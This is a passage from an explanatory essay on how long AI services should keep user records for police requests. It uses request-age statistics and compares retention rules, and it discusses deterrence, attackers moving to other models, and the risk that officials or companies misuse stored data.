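The Australian figures also show that the exponential distribution underestimates requests for old data. For the federal police, it works well up to six months but predicts that about 2% of the data would be more than two years old, when the true share was 6%. The error is much larger for all Australian agencies together. About 87% of their requests were for data up to three months old, partly because lookups of current customers count as zero months. A curve fitted to that share predicts that about one request in 3,400 would concern data more than a year old, but the actual figure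 was one in 23. A legislator who relied on the average delay would therefore underestimate how many investigations need old records.

The number of requests matters as well as the percentages. OpenAI received 794 government requests in the first half of 2026, so a service with a tenth as many users might receive about 160 a year. If all of them concerned past events and arrived an average of 60 days after the event, keeping everyone's records for six months instead of 30 days would let the company answer about 89 more of them. The company would then hold 300 billion more records at any time, or roughly 3.4 billion for each extra answer. Extending the period from six months to a year would let it answer only about eight more requests and add 370 billion records, or nearly 50 billion for each extra answer.

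With the federal police's actual figures, keeping records for a second six months would let the company answer another 21% of requests, instead of another 5%. But the federal police make only about 4% of Australian requests, so their needs are a better argument for a longer period in particular kinds of case than for keeping everyone's records for a year.

Rule C would work better against repeat offenders than the 39% figure implies. If someone uses the service for fraud every week, police can preserve the last month of records even when the first victim comes forward late. For a single crime, police would have to act within 30 days of it.

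### What the arithmetic leaves out

Each request counts equally in the percentages, whether it concerns a stolen bank card or a planned massacre. If the 500 malicious users in Rule B's group could do far more damage than the others, 70% would understate Rule B's value. If one of the few requests that needed year-old records could prevent hundreds of deaths, those records might be worth keeping despite the poor average return. Settling this by calculation requires estimating how likely such a case is and how much the records would help.

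Deterrence can make a successful rule look worse. If Rule A deterred half of the malicious users, the search would still flag about 100,000 innocent people, and the malicious share of those flagged would fall from 1% to 0.5%. The calculation also omits innocent people who stop asking about an illness because they know the company keeps a record.

Malicious users can also change services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* points out that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, so one company's logs may show only part of it. If half of the 1,000 malicious users switched to models running on their own computers, police could get records for only about 50% of the cases Rule A was meant to cover.

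Officials and companies may misuse the records they hold. An official who wanted to look up a former partner would find a year of records under Rule A, but usually no more than 30 days under the other two. A company may also find other uses for records, even those of a small verified group. In late October 2026, OpenAI told members of its Daybreak Blue cybersecurity programme that it would use data from sessions on their personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had chosen not to share it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). Some members feared that OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with them. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, later said that they could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent misuse.
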